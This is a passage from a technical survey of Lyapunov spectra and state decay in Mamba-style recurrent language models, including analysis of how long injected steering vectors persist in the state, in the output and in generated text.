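The matrix $S$ moves each stored input along by one place and drops the oldest, so $S^3 = 0$. The matrix $D_t$ is diagonal, with entries $e^{\Delta_t A_i}$. $K_t$ describes how the stored inputs affect the modes, including through $\Delta_t$ and $B_t$. The upper right block is zero because the modes do not affect the stored inputs of their own layer.

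Since the tokens are fixed, the new state of a layer depends on the old states of that layer and of those below it. For three layers the full step Jacobian therefore has the form

$$J_t = \begin{pmatrix} J_t^{(1)} & 0 & 0 \\ * & J_t^{(2)} & 0 \\ * & * & J_t^{(3)} \end{pmatrix},$$

where the stars mark the effects of lower layers on higher ones. As in the stacked networks of Vogt and colleagues, each diagonal block of the Jacobian product is the product of that layer's own blocks. Under the assumptions above, the long-run exponents of the whole model are the values $A_i\bar\Delta$ from all its layers, plus exponents of minus infinity for the stored inputs.

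A two-layer example shows why the coupling does not create a new long-run rate. Suppose that one mode in the lower layer keeps a fraction $a$ per step, one in the upper layer keeps $b$, and the lower mode adds $q$ times its old value to the upper one. A perturbation of size 1 in the lower mode produces a perturbation in the upper mode of

$$q\,\frac{a^t - b^t}{a - b}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q\,t\,a^{t-1}\ \text{ if } a = b.$$

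The slower of the two rates determines the long-run decay. The coupling can still cause transient growth, even though neither layer can amplify a perturbation of its own state. With $a = b = 0.99$ and $q = 1$, the perturbation in the upper layer reaches 37 after about 100 steps and falls below 1 only at step 645.

The size of $q$ depends partly on the upper layer's state. A change in that layer's input changes $\Delta_t$, which changes the retained part of mode $i$ by an amount proportional to $A_i e^{\Delta_t A_i} h_{t-1,i}$. A larger state therefore makes a layer more sensitive to the layers below it, although its Lyapunov exponents stay the same if $\bar\Delta$ is unchanged.

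With this derivation, full spectra take little compute. A model with 64 layers, 5,120 channels per layer and 16 modes per channel has 5.2 million finite exponents. To compute them on a text, a program only needs to average the step size of each of the 327,680 channels over that text. Measuring transient growth still requires Jacobian-vector products through the whole model.

### A stability theorem and its test

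Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, prove that the largest exponent of a Mamba or Mamba-2 layer is never positive. They wanted to know whether rounding errors from reduced-precision arithmetic might grow exponentially as the layer processes a text. Their proof multiplies the diagonal factors and uses the signs of $A$, which is negative, and $\Delta$, which is nonnegative. They conclude that if the old state and the current input both change by $\epsilon$, the resulting difference grows no faster than $\epsilon e^{\zeta t}$ for some $\zeta \le 0$.

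A largest Lyapunov exponent of zero does not guarantee that nearby trajectories converge, although Halloran and colleagues write that they ultimately do whenever the exponent is at most zero. For example, two copies of a unit that adds up its inputs stay the same distance apart forever if they receive the same inputs. In Mamba, every factor in the Jacobian product is strictly below 1, but the average step size $\Delta$ can be so close to zero that the decay is negligible over any realistic length of text.

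The proof differentiates only with respect to the previous state, so it omits how a changed input affects $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$. Reduced precision perturbs the inputs at every token, and the resulting errors can add up even if each one decays. With a half-life of 693 tokens, equal errors of size $\epsilon$ at every token can accumulate to about $1{,}000\,\epsilon$. The theorem also covers only one layer at a time, so it doesn't limit transient growth across layers.

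To test the practical consequences, Halloran and colleagues ran pretrained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters in full precision and in two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16. They compared accuracies on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and averaged the absolute differences over prompts with 0, 1, 3 and 5 worked examples. Pythia is a family of Transformers trained on the same text as Mamba.

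| Mean shift in accuracy, in percentage points | Mamba | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, FP16 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Pretrained, BF16 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| After fine-tuning, FP16 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| After fine-tuning, BF16 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Before fine-tuning, Mamba shifted less in FP16 but more in BF16. After fine-tuning, it shifted less in both formats. These results suggest that reduced precision is safe with Mamba, but they are weak evidence for the theorem because small models often score close to chance on MMLU, and their average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. Comparing the states token by token in full and reduced precision would test the theorem much more directly.

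### Models that forget too little

Negative exponents guarantee that an input's contribution to a layer's state eventually decays, but its half-life may be longer than any text the layer processes. In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tracked how much of the first token's contribution remained in the heads of a Mamba-2 layer. Three of the eight heads they plotted retained over 99.7% of it after 8,000 tokens. If the decay continued at that rate, the half-life in those heads would be at least 1.8 million tokens.

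Long retention damages recall because tokens overlap in the state. When the layer reads the state with one token's key, it also retrieves part of every other token whose key is not perpendicular to that one. If the keys were random directions in 128 dimensions and nothing decayed, 8,000 stored tokens would produce interference about 8 times as large as the wanted value. Trained keys presumably overlap much less, but some interference would remain because 128 dimensions can hold only 128 mutually perpendicular directions.

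Chen and colleagues hid a five-digit passkey in a long text. All but the smallest Mamba-2 model retrieved it almost perfectly in texts of up to 8,000 tokens, but beyond 16,000 they retrieved it poorly or not at all, even when it was among the most recent tokens. Rapid decay would not explain this failure, because it would have spared recent passkeys. Multiplying the retention factor by 0.9999 at each step and the write weights by 0.75 reduced the loss on long texts without any training. The first multiplier alone limits half-lives to about 6,900 tokens. The change made predictions on short texts worse because it also weakened writes to the state.

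They attribute the failure to a state that is too large for the training texts, which lets the model perform well in training without learning to forget. When they trained a model on 512-token sequences, its recall within that length improved as training continued, but its recall beyond that length got worse. The minimum training length at which models learned to forget grew linearly with state size.

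Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, attribute the failure to states that didn't arise in training. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba-2, the standard deviation of the state nearly doubled between token 2,048, where training sequences ended, and token 8,192. This growth doesn't require a positive Lyapunov exponent. Modes with very long half-lives behave almost like running sums, and a sum of four times as many independent writes has twice the standard deviation. The later layers then receive states unlike any they received in training.

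Buitrago Ruiz and Gu measure how much early tokens still matter by comparing the model's predictions with and without the beginning of the text. They call the difference between the two probability distributions Effective Remembrance. Models that failed on long texts depended heavily on tokens from thousands of steps earlier. Effective Remembrance measures the effect of a large perturbation on the whole model, which the Lyapunov exponents of individual layers cannot measure.

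Their repair starts some training sequences from the final state of an unrelated sequence instead of zero. After 500 extra training steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on 2,000-token sequences could process 128,000 tokens without the usual loss of quality. Large states are not harmful in themselves, since the repaired 130-million-parameter model had larger states than the original at almost all positions, but their spread stayed nearly constant beyond the training length. The repair also reduced the influence of distant tokens. Comparing the mean step sizes before and after the repair would show whether the models had learned shorter half-lives or had learned to read the same slow modes differently.

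An experiment with weaker decay seems to contradict Chen and colleagues. In *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report that the perplexity of a 780-million-parameter Mamba-2 on books rises from 21 at 4,000 tokens to 2,320 at 8,000 and 7,531 at 32,000. Their variant, which adjusts $\Delta$ to suppress cumulative decay, kept perplexity between 10 and 16 on a separate long-text test. Both more and less forgetting therefore helped. This is probably because a smaller $\Delta$ also weakens writing to the state, so both changes slow the state's build-up.

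On LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, the variant scored 9.6 and the original model scored 7.1. LongMamba, a method that leaves less relevant tokens out of the state update, scored 13.7 despite having slightly higher perplexity than the variant. Wang and colleagues argue that a state of fixed size must eventually map different histories to states too similar to distinguish, even without decay.

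### Designing the decay spectrum

Since the exponents follow directly from the parameters, a designer can choose them before training. Cao measures how far two modes duplicate each other by the overlap of their decay curves. If the exponents are $-p_i$ and $-p_j$, the overlap is

$$\mu_{ij} = \frac{2\sqrt{p_i p_j}}{p_i + p_j},$$

which is 1 for identical modes and depends only on the ratio of the rates. With the standard starting values, the modes at −1 and −2 overlap by 0.943, while those at −15 and −16 overlap by 0.9995, so the fast modes are nearly redundant. Sixteen modes with geometrically spaced time constants from 1 to 2,048 tokens would each overlap their neighbour by 0.969.

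Cao proves that geometric spacing is the best choice when correlations in the data decay as a power of distance, as studies suggest they roughly do in natural language. With geometric spacing, the approximation error for $N$ modes and texts of $T$ tokens falls exponentially with $N/\ln T$. With equal spacing, the error falls much more slowly, and random starting values tend to place some modes very close together.

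In a fixed geometric spectrum, the slowest modes are of little use early in a text, when there is no distant past to remember. At position $t$ in a text of $T$ tokens, only a fraction $\ln t/\ln T$ of the modes is useful, which is half of them at token 256 of 65,536. Cao therefore stretches the time constants as the text gets longer. If a mode's decay rate at token $t$ is $c/t$, a perturbation shrinks in proportion to $t^{-c}$, so it has no fixed half-life, and its Lyapunov exponent is zero even though it eventually disappears.

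In models with 180 and 440 million parameters, the method consistently improved scores on language-modelling benchmarks and substantially improved long-range retrieval in Mamba-2. The results for RWKV-7, Gated DeltaNet and two other architectures were competitive or better. The retrieval gains fit the theory, but the method changes both the spacing and the scaling, so the gains alone don't show which change matters more.

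### Phase and damping in Mamba-3

Two models with the same largest exponent may preserve different information. Liang and Song compare Mamba-3's rotating pairs with pairs that behave like a damped spring. An underdamped spring oscillates as it settles, while an overdamped one returns slowly without oscillating. With a natural frequency of 0.1 per step, an underdamped pair can decay at a rate of 0.02 in both directions, which gives a half-life of 35 steps. An overdamped pair can have the same slow rate of 0.02, but its other rate is then 0.50, so one direction has a half-life of 1.4 steps. Critical damping, the boundary between the two, gives both directions a rate of 0.1 and a half-life of 6.9 steps.

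The trained models of each kind had the same state dimension and the same rule for writing and reading. One task was parity, which requires tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Rotating the state by half a circle each time the input is a one solves this task, whereas a positive decay factor can never reverse the state's direction. Scores near zero are no better than guessing.

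| Scaled accuracy, % | Parity | Counting modulo 3 | Arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underdamped (Mamba-3) | 100.0 | 95.3 | 95.7 |
| Critically damped | 3.2 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Overdamped | 3.3 | 0.6 | 81.6 |
| Mamba-3 with fixed rotation | 4.1 | 0.9 | 25.5 |
| Mamba-3 without rotation | 3.0 | 0.8 | 49.0 |

Fixed rotation failed too, so the angle has to depend on the input.

In trained 1.5-billion-parameter models, Liang and Song set the rotation angles to zero in groups of neighbouring layers. Accuracy changed little at recalling facts but fell substantially at predicting a word from the preceding passage. Removing, reversing or shuffling the angles also damaged predictions on long texts. Without rotation, new writes aligned more closely with the retained state and the state grew larger, as in the constant-write example above. Removing the angles does not change the decay factors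 in the first affected layer, so a change in that layer's exponents cannot explain the damage.

The researchers also trained models from scratch with and without rotation, because damage to a model that learned to use rotation doesn't prove that rotation is necessary. In the 444-million-parameter models, rotation lowered perplexity beyond the 2,000-token training length and raised the average score on long-document tasks from 10.6 to 13.2. In the 187-million-parameter models, rotation also lowered perplexity, but the average task score was 9.5 with rotation and 9.8 without.

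### Which tokens and modes carry information

A long half-life is useful only if the layer has written the right information into the state. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a name to look up, followed by a phonebook. The models only had to store one number, so state size should not have limited them, yet accuracy fell as the phonebook got longer. Marking the correct entry with one extra word more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phonebooks.

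Yarden and colleagues then copied the step sizes for the ten digits of the number from the run with the mark to the run without it. This raised accuracy almost to the level of the marked run, and the reverse copy lowered it to the level of the unmarked run. Scaling these step sizes up made accuracy nearly perfect, and scaling them down reduced it to nearly zero. Changing these ten step sizes can thus determine whether the model answers correctly while barely changing the exponents. If all step sizes in a 5,000-token text started out equal, increasing ten of them tenfold would raise the mean, and hence every exponent, by only 1.8%.

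Yarden and colleagues attribute the failure to two successive delays. In the unmarked text, an entry's relevance took nearly ten layers to become fully readable from the token's representation, and longer to appear in the step sizes. By then the text had passed through some of the layers where correct step sizes would have helped most.

Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, measures which modes contribute to a channel's output. Because the modes do not mix, the output is an exact sum of their contributions. If $m_{t,i}$ is the contribution of mode $i$ at token $t$, including the channel's output gate, the squared error from dropping a set $\mathcal{D}$ of modes is

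$$\sum_{i,j \in \mathcal{D}} G_{ij}, \qquad G_{ij} = \sum_t m_{t,i}\,m_{t,j}.$$

A single run therefore gives the error for every possible set. The off-diagonal terms matter because two modes may make large contributions that cancel, in which case dropping both adds little error.

Bhattacharya applied this to models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters on prose, code and technical text. The importance of each mode changed with the text, and the slow modes varied most. In the most affected layers, choosing the best half of the modes separately for each 1,024-token passage gave about half the error of a fixed choice. Replacing the write weights $B_t$ with their average almost eliminated the variation in importance, while averaging $\Delta$ had hardly any effect. This is compatible with the phonebook results, because all the modes in a channel share the same $\Delta$, which controls how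 strongly a token enters the channel, while $B_t$ controls which modes receive it.

Half-lives are therefore a poor guide to which modes can be removed. In the 130-million-parameter model, keeping the half of the modes with the highest average output energy raised perplexity from 12.4 to 14.2, while choosing half by step-size activity raised it to 52.5. Choosing modes using the same passage on which the model was scored gave a perplexity of 11.8, lower than the full model's, but that information would not be available during generation. When the modes were chosen using the first half of each passage and perplexity was measured only on the second half, the reduced model no longer did better than the full model.

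The error formula is exact for Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model of the same design. Mamba-2 mixes the contributions in a normalisation step after the state, so Bhattacharya measured the effect on perplexity directly. The 1,024-token passages are also too short to show how a model uses modes with half-lives of many thousands of tokens.

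## How long an injected steering signal lasts

A steering signal is a vector that a researcher adds to a network's activations or state to change its later behavior, for instance to make a language model write in French. A Mamba layer's half-lives show how long it retains the vector. How long the vector affects the text also depends on where it is added, whether the model uses it when processing later tokens, and how close the model was to producing a different word.

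### From injection to output

For a signal small enough that the linear prediction holds, one can estimate survival in four steps:

1. Find the change $u_k$ that the injection makes to the state at step $k$.
2. Multiply it by the Jacobian product from step $k$ to the step of interest, which gives $u_t = T_{t,k}u_k$.
3. Apply the readout, $\Delta z_t = C_t u_t$, where $z_t$ holds the logits (the scores that a softmax turns into token probabilities) and $C_t$ is their derivative with respect to the state.
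4. Compare $\Delta z_t$ with the change needed to alter the output.

The first step is trivial if the researcher adds the vector directly to the state. Most steering vectors are instead added to the residual stream, a separate vector for each token that passes up through the layers. A vector $s$ added there at one token therefore reaches later tokens only through what the layers above write into their states. Each such state changes by $u_k = B_k s$, where $B_k$ is the derivative of the state with respect to the residual stream at that layer. In a transformer, the layers above store changed keys and values instead.

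Within a single token, the added vector can pass through many layers with almost none of it converted into other activity. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes an experiment that added a steering vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all 14 cases, the subtraction eliminated the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late in the network, at around blocks 22–24 in a Qwen model and 18–25 in a Llama model. This persistence across layers does not imply that anything survives to the next token.

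If the researcher injects at several steps, the surviving changes add up:

$$u_t = \sum_{k \le t} T_{t,k}\,u_k.$$

While residual-stream steering is active, it also changes the current token's logits directly. That part disappears as soon as the injection stops.

For the last step, suppose that the top token leads its nearest rival by 2 logits. A model that always picks the top token changes its choice only if the signal reduces this lead by more than 2. A model that samples responds to smaller changes. Its odds of picking the top token over the rival are 7.4 to 1, and a shift of 0.5 towards the rival reduces them to 4.5 to 1.

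### One dose or many

Take a state direction that retains 0.99 of its contents per step, and suppose that one dose shifts the difference between two tokens by 0.05 logits. A single dose can't close a gap of 2. If the same dose arrives at every step, the total after $n$ steps is

$$1 + 0.99 + \dots + 0.99^{n-1} = \frac{1 - 0.99^n}{1 - 0.99}$$

doses, which approaches 100. The shift therefore approaches 5 logits and passes 2 at the 51st dose. When the injection stops, what has built up halves every 69 steps, so from its full size it stays above 2 for another 91 steps.

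Rotation, as in Mamba-3, would reduce this build-up. A hundred doses together may also be far outside the range where the linear prediction holds, even if one dose is well within it.

Giving a full dose at the first step and 1% of a dose at each later step holds the signal at a chosen level instead of letting it build up, because each later dose replaces exactly what decays. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) proposes a similar schedule, with steering that starts strong and weakens during generation, because constant steering caused problems in multi-step reasoning. That schedule has its own adjustable decay parameters, so it would match the network's retention only by coincidence or deliberate tuning.

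Real signals usually spread over directions with different half-lives. For example, with a fixed readout, 90% of a signal's initial effect might come from directions with a half-life of 5 steps and 10% from directions with a half-life of 500 steps.

| Steps after injection | Fast part | Slow part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 9.9% | 55% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 9.9% | 32% |
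| 50 | 0.09% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| 500 | 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

After 50 steps, about 9% of the effect remains, and 99% of that is the slowly decaying part. Someone who measured only the first 10 steps would infer a half-life of about 6 steps and predict 0.4% at step 50, which is too low by a factor of 27. Using only the largest exponent, which gives a half-life of 500 steps, would lead to a prediction of 93%, which is too high.

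Injecting the same mixed dose at every step eventually leaves 91% of the accumulated signal in the slow directions, although they receive only a tenth of each dose. The fast part levels off at 7 times the total effect of one dose, and the slow part at 72 times. This build-up takes thousands of steps, so a short experiment would miss most of it.

Constant steering can also change the half-lives. In Mamba, adding a vector to the residual stream changes the step sizes that later layers compute. If it raised the mean step size from 0.01 to 0.02 in a mode with $A = -1$, the half-life would fall from 69 tokens to 35, both for the steering signal and for everything else in that mode. The Jacobian product should therefore be computed from the steered run.

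### State, output and behavior

The question of how long a signal lasts has at least three answers, and they can differ by orders of magnitude.

Persistence in the state is the size of $u_t$ relative to $u_k$, and visibility in the output is the difference in next-token probabilities between the steered and unsteered copies when both process the same text. In the mixed example above, a readout that excluded the slow directions would show less than 0.1% of the original effect at step 50, although the state still held about 9% of the signal. Since $C_t$ depends on the current token, the signal might become visible again at step 200 if a question there produces a readout that includes the slow directions.

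Persistence in behavior is how long the model's text remains different, for example in language or tone. The difference can end before the signal does if no token choice is close enough for the signal to change. It can also last much longer than the signal, because each generated token becomes an input.

Suppose a signal with a half-life of 5 steps makes a model begin its answer with a French word. By step 50, less than 0.1% of the signal remains in the state. But a French word makes another French word likely, and if the model continues in French with probability 0.995 at each token, the French passage lasts 200 tokens on average, whatever the signal's half-life. The Jacobian product along a fixed text cannot predict this length, because the steered and unsteered copies no longer read the same text.

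Replaying recorded text separates the steering effect carried by the network's state from the effect carried by the text it generated. The experimenter records a steered and an unsteered run from the same prompt, then feeds both texts to two copies of the network, one with the starting state from each run, and compares their predictions at later tokens.

| State at the start | Reads the unsteered text | Reads the steered text |
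|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | Baseline | Effect of the changed tokens |
| Steered | Effect of the remaining signal | Both effects |

*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that briefly steering a transformer at the start could control how it formatted its final answer after a stretch of reasoning. The paper leaves open whether a lasting internal state or the generated tokens carried the effect.

*VERS* (2026), a study of steering that reduces expressed doubt in reasoning models, provides evidence that cached changes alone can matter little. The method adds a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer, and its effect did not fade over long answers. In 789 steered answers totalling 1.93 million tokens, about 1% of tokens came directly after a steered break, where steering changed the probability by a median factor of 793. Steering could affect all other tokens only through the cache of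 stored keys and values, and this effect was very small. The steady effect over long answers therefore doesn't show that a single injection lasts, because the method keeps adding the vector. The words chosen after each break could also carry the effect forward.

### When the output becomes the next input

Feedback is easier to analyse if the model feeds back a continuous vector instead of a discrete token. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) studies such a loop in pretrained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. These models are transformers, so the results do not measure how long the state of a recurrent network such as Mamba retains a signal.

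The model reads a fixed prompt and one further input vector $x$. The loop then averages the embeddings (input vectors) of all tokens, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and feeds this average back in place of $x$:

$$F(x) = E^{\top}\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(z(x)/\tau\big).$$

$E$ holds the embeddings and $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how evenly the softmax spreads the probability. The same map applies at every step because the prompt stays the same and each new vector replaces the last. Ordinary generation is a different system because the text grows and every token is a discrete choice.

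In models that use the same embeddings for input and output, the derivative of the loop is

$$DF(x) = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\Sigma_p\,J(x).$$

$J$ is the derivative of the transformer's final internal vector with respect to $x$. $\Sigma_p$ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the predicted probabilities, and it is large when several tokens with different embeddings each have substantial probability.

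With two tokens whose embeddings are a distance $D$ apart, the readout factor $\Sigma_p/\tau$ along the line between them is $p(1-p)D^2/\tau$, where $p$ is the probability of one token. If their logits differ by 1, the factor is $0.025D^2$ at a temperature of 10, $0.197D^2$ at 1 and $0.0005D^2$ at 0.1. It is small at high temperature because it is divided by $\tau$, and at low temperature because one token takes nearly all the probability, so the average embedding hardly moves when the logits change.

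Jones proves that the loop contracts above a certain temperature. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, this threshold is at least 2,700, but in four long sweeps without steering, chaos occurred only between temperatures of about 0.6 and 1.9. The threshold is so much higher because the proof assumes the greatest possible amplification at every step. At low temperature, the argument rules out chaos only where the top token stays clearly ahead, because near a tie the readout factor grows as the temperature falls.

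Between these extremes, the loop settled into repeating text at some settings and was chaotic at others. Jones estimated the largest exponent by the two-run method and counted a setting as chaotic if the exponent exceeded 0.001 and the run had no short period. In the region he examined most closely, 30% of the settings met this test. In a random sample of those settings, about a quarter later settled into a repeating loop within 100,000 steps, so some of this chaos was transient.

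Steering added a constant vector at a middle layer, at every position in the prompt and at the fed-back vector. The derivative of a constant is zero, so steering affects the growth of perturbations only by moving the loop to states where $\Sigma_p$ or $J$ is different. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, most of the added growth came from the readout. The readout contributed 2.58 more per step, in natural-log units, in chaotic settings than in nearly unsteered settings at the same temperature, while the network contributed 0.07 less.

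A second test evaluated the steered and unsteered models at the same recorded states and combined the readout of one with the network derivative of the other. In 14 chaotic settings, taking only the readout from the steered model raised growth by 0.81 per step, while taking only the network derivative from it lowered growth by 0.49. Because the states were the same, this test separates their effects better than the first one. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the readout contributed only 0.23, with a confidence interval that included zero, so the result may not hold across models.

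The meaning of the steering vector had little effect on whether the loop became chaotic. In one scan, a vector built from philosophical sentences produced chaos at 6.8% of the settings, and three random vectors of the same length produced it at 7.6%, 8.3% and 12.5%. The vector's direction did affect which texts the loop produced.

At one setting, the steered model repeated "is it" when started from one state, with a Lyapunov exponent of −1.29, and alternated irregularly between "The question" and "The existence" when started from another, with an exponent of 0.095. A temporary push from one basin to the other would therefore have a permanent effect, even though any small perturbation to the "is it" loop halves in about half a step.

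Jones also measured how much feedback contributes to differences between answers. Changing only how a graphics processor groups requests into batches introduces tiny rounding differences. With Soft Thinking, a published method that feeds back averaged embeddings, these changed 21% of the answers to 256 school mathematics problems. Only 6% changed when both runs received the same recorded inputs, so most of the changes depended on feedback. The model answered only 22–30% of the problems correctly with Soft Thinking. With ordinary decoding, it answered 89% correctly, and the batching change altered 2.3% of its answers.

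### Adding a vector to a recurrent state

The steering in Jones's loop never stops. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) came closer to testing a one-off injection in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, where they steered Mamba and RWKV-5, a predecessor of RWKV-7. To build a steering vector, they ran a model on pairs of prompts that differed in one respect and subtracted the average activations for one side of the pairs from the average for the other. They calculated a state vector from the recurrent state in the same way.

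The story-generation experiment used a single contrasting pair of instructions and added the resulting state vector once, at the last token before the response. With the pair "Use French" and "Write in English", the 7-billion-parameter RWKV-5 responded to "Tell me a story about dogs" in French. A vector pointing from love toward hate produced a story about sullen, unfriendly dogs with charred fur.

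Adding the vector once was therefore enough to change a whole passage. The stories do not show how long the vector persisted in the state. Paulo and colleagues report no decay curve for them, and French words or charred dogs already in the text would keep a story in French or on the same subject even if the vector had faded. Feeding the French story to an unsteered copy would show how strongly the words alone keep the model writing in French.

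In a separate test with multiple-choice questions about behaviors such as hallucination and survival instinct, steering the state changed both models' answers. Steering both the state and the residual stream generally had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but a smaller effect than the sum of their individual effects. Paulo and colleagues suggest that steering the residual stream already influences the state.

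In a linear system, two pushes to the same state add, so that overlap doesn't by itself explain the shortfall. Some nonlinearity must limit the combined effect. The conversion from logits to probabilities is nonlinear, but it has little effect for changes of the size seen in Mamba, where residual-stream steering moved probabilities by at most 15 percentage points. Two pushes that each raise a probability from 50% to 65% would raise it to 77.5% if their logits added, only 2.5 points short of the sum. A much larger shortfall would have to arise inside the network.

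### Reading and editing Mamba's state

A signal can remain in the state while it is invisible elsewhere. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, looked for words that are represented inside a Mamba model but that it has not written. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, computes the derivative of the model's final internal vectors at the current and later tokens with respect to the current state, averaged over 1,000 texts. It therefore combines the second and third steps of the survival procedure, propagation and readout, for an average text. The training texts had at most 128 tokens, so the lens gives no weight to effects beyond that distance.

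One test prompt was a question about what lies north of the US state with the Space Needle. The word "Seattle" isn't in the prompt, but at one layer of Mamba-2 the state lens ranked it first from the end of "Needle" to the last token. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 at every layer over the tokens "its northern border", then returned to first place at the end. In a question about emeralds as a birthstone, however, "May" appeared in the residual stream near the end but never in the state's top 100.

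During the last quarter of 80-word lists, an average of 7.5 earlier words in Mamba-1 and 6.7 in Mamba-2 ranked among the state lens's top five at some layer. Earlier content therefore remains readable, but the original perturbation may not have survived, because a layer can read a word from its state and write it again, or an upper layer can store a fresh copy. Perturbing the state when the word first appears and following that perturbation layer by layer with the Jacobian product would show whether it survived or the word was rewritten.

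Wang and Reid also edited the state at every position in the prompt, moving it from one concept's direction towards another's. Because they injected the edit repeatedly, their results concern what an edit can do while it is being applied.

When the task was to name the edited concept, editing the state and the residual stream together with an improved rule put the new concept among the top five next-token predictions in 333 of 335 trials for Mamba-2 and 677 of 728 for Mamba-3. Editing the state alone could also steer the answers.

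Getting the models to reason with the new concept was much harder. If a model is working out the language of a country, replacing Brazil with Mexico should change its answer from Portuguese to Spanish. On such two-step questions, editing Mamba-3's state alone gave the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, but editing both the state and the residual stream gave it in none. The models often named the new concept instead of answering the question about it. An edit can therefore persist and appear in the output without redirecting the computation that was supposed to use it. Wang and Reid caution that the model may not know the answer to the altered question.

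### Predicting an effect from the gates

Jack Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, comes closest to carrying out the whole survival calculation. He studied Gated DeltaNet layers in the language model Qwen3.5-0.8B. Suppose that an edit adds $\epsilon\, v w^{\top}$ to the state at step $k$, storing a value $v$ under a key $w$. His formula for the change in a token's logit at a later step $t$ is

$$\Delta z_{t} \approx \epsilon\,\Big(\prod_{s=k+1}^{t}\alpha_s\Big)\,(w^{\top}q_t)\,(v^{\top}e),$$

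where $\alpha_s$ is the forget gate, $q_t$ is the query with which the layer reads its state, and $e$ is the output vector of the token. The product of gates describes survival in the state, and the other two factors describe visibility in the output.

The gate product omits the selective erasure in these layers, so the formula works only for edits whose direction $w$ has little overlap with later keys. But an edit affects the layer's output only when a later query overlaps with $w$. The most useful edits therefore lie in directions that overlap often with later queries but rarely with later keys. The formula also leaves out how later layers transform $v$ before it reaches the model's output.

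Young reports that the formula explains 98% of the variance in measured logit changes at one head (one of a layer's parallel memories). Young says in the main text that the formula has no fitted parameters, but in the appendix fits a scaling factor by least squares for each combination of prompt, edit and evaluated token. This factor replaces the gate product and absorbs the effect of the later layers. The 98% is therefore stronger evidence for the form of the equation than for its ability to predict decay, although Young says the fitted factors roughly track the gates.

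The formula did less well in a test where it was used to choose the directions. It predicted the correct sign in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the correlation between predicted and measured changes was only 0.16. In Mamba-2 and a larger Qwen model, its predictions of logit changes were less accurate than using the average change as every prediction.

He then steered generation by writing a chosen direction into the state at three consecutive positions, at three times the size of the model's own writes. In 300 contexts where the target token initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the share of 20-token continuations containing the target rose from 33.3% to 100%. Across all 1,200 contexts, including those with frequent, rare and semantically chosen targets, the share rose from 8.3% to 25%, so all 300 successes with steering came from the first group.

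When the edit was six times the size of an ordinary write, the overall share fell to 16.7%, a drop that could not have been predicted linearly. The same kind of edit had no effect in 3,600 trials on Mamba-2. A 20-token window also reveals little about how long the signal lasts, because the target counts as a success whether it appears at the first token or the last.

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) steered models by multiplying activations instead of adding to them. They looked for a layer that seemed to restrict the flow of information, then multiplied selected activations there by 5 or 2. Scores improved by an average of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba, they selected 668 of 768 activation subspaces, so the method is closer to amplifying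 a whole layer than to injecting a specific signal.

Steering by multiplication amplifies whatever the layer carries at each token, so it adds no separate signal whose decay could be measured. It may also change the step sizes in later layers, and thus the half-lives. Better benchmark scores cannot show whether information lasted longer or became easier to read.

### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have measured how a steering signal decays in a trained language model and compared that decay with the model's Lyapunov spectrum. Halloran and colleagues used Lyapunov exponents to study small changes in Mamba, such as rounding errors, but did not apply them to steering.

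*LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) is the nearest match, and it measures both a largest Lyapunov exponent and recovery from finite perturbations. Its models pass a row of bits repeatedly through the same layers, and each pass should apply Rule 30, which computes each new bit from three neighboring bits. The recovery test rotates every token's internal vector by a chosen angle in a random direction at one pass, then lets the model run through pass 60. A model that breaks down counts as recovered if it returns to five correct passes in a row within 15 passes.

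The test checks each row against the model's own previous row, so a recovered run's bits can differ from the original run's forever, as long as the run follows the rule. Recovery means that the computation is valid again, even if the perturbation has not decayed.

A direct comparison could use a small Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet model, for which the leading exponents are affordable:

1. Choose several hundred starting points in texts from one homogeneous source, and compute the leading exponents on those texts with the QR algorithm, as Vogt and colleagues did for LSTMs. The runs should be several times longer than the longest half-life of interest.
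2. At each starting point, add a steering vector to the state once. Repeat with the opposite sign, with random vectors of the same length, and with sizes from very small to the size used in practice.
3. Let the steered and unsteered copies read the same text. Record the difference between their states and between their next-token probabilities after 1, 2, 5, 10 steps and so on, up to several thousand.
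4. Compare the measured differences with three predictions: one from the largest exponent alone, one from all the leading exponents and the signal's initial share in each direction, and one from the Jacobian product on that particular text.
5. Let both copies generate freely from the same random draws, and measure how long the steered behavior lasts. Replay the recorded texts to separate the effect of the tokens from that of the remaining signal.

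The spectrum alone is not enough to make the second prediction. In the mixed example, it would give the half-lives of 5 and 500 steps but not the 90% and 10% shares, which depend on the steering vector. Those shares should come from the covariant Lyapunov vectors.

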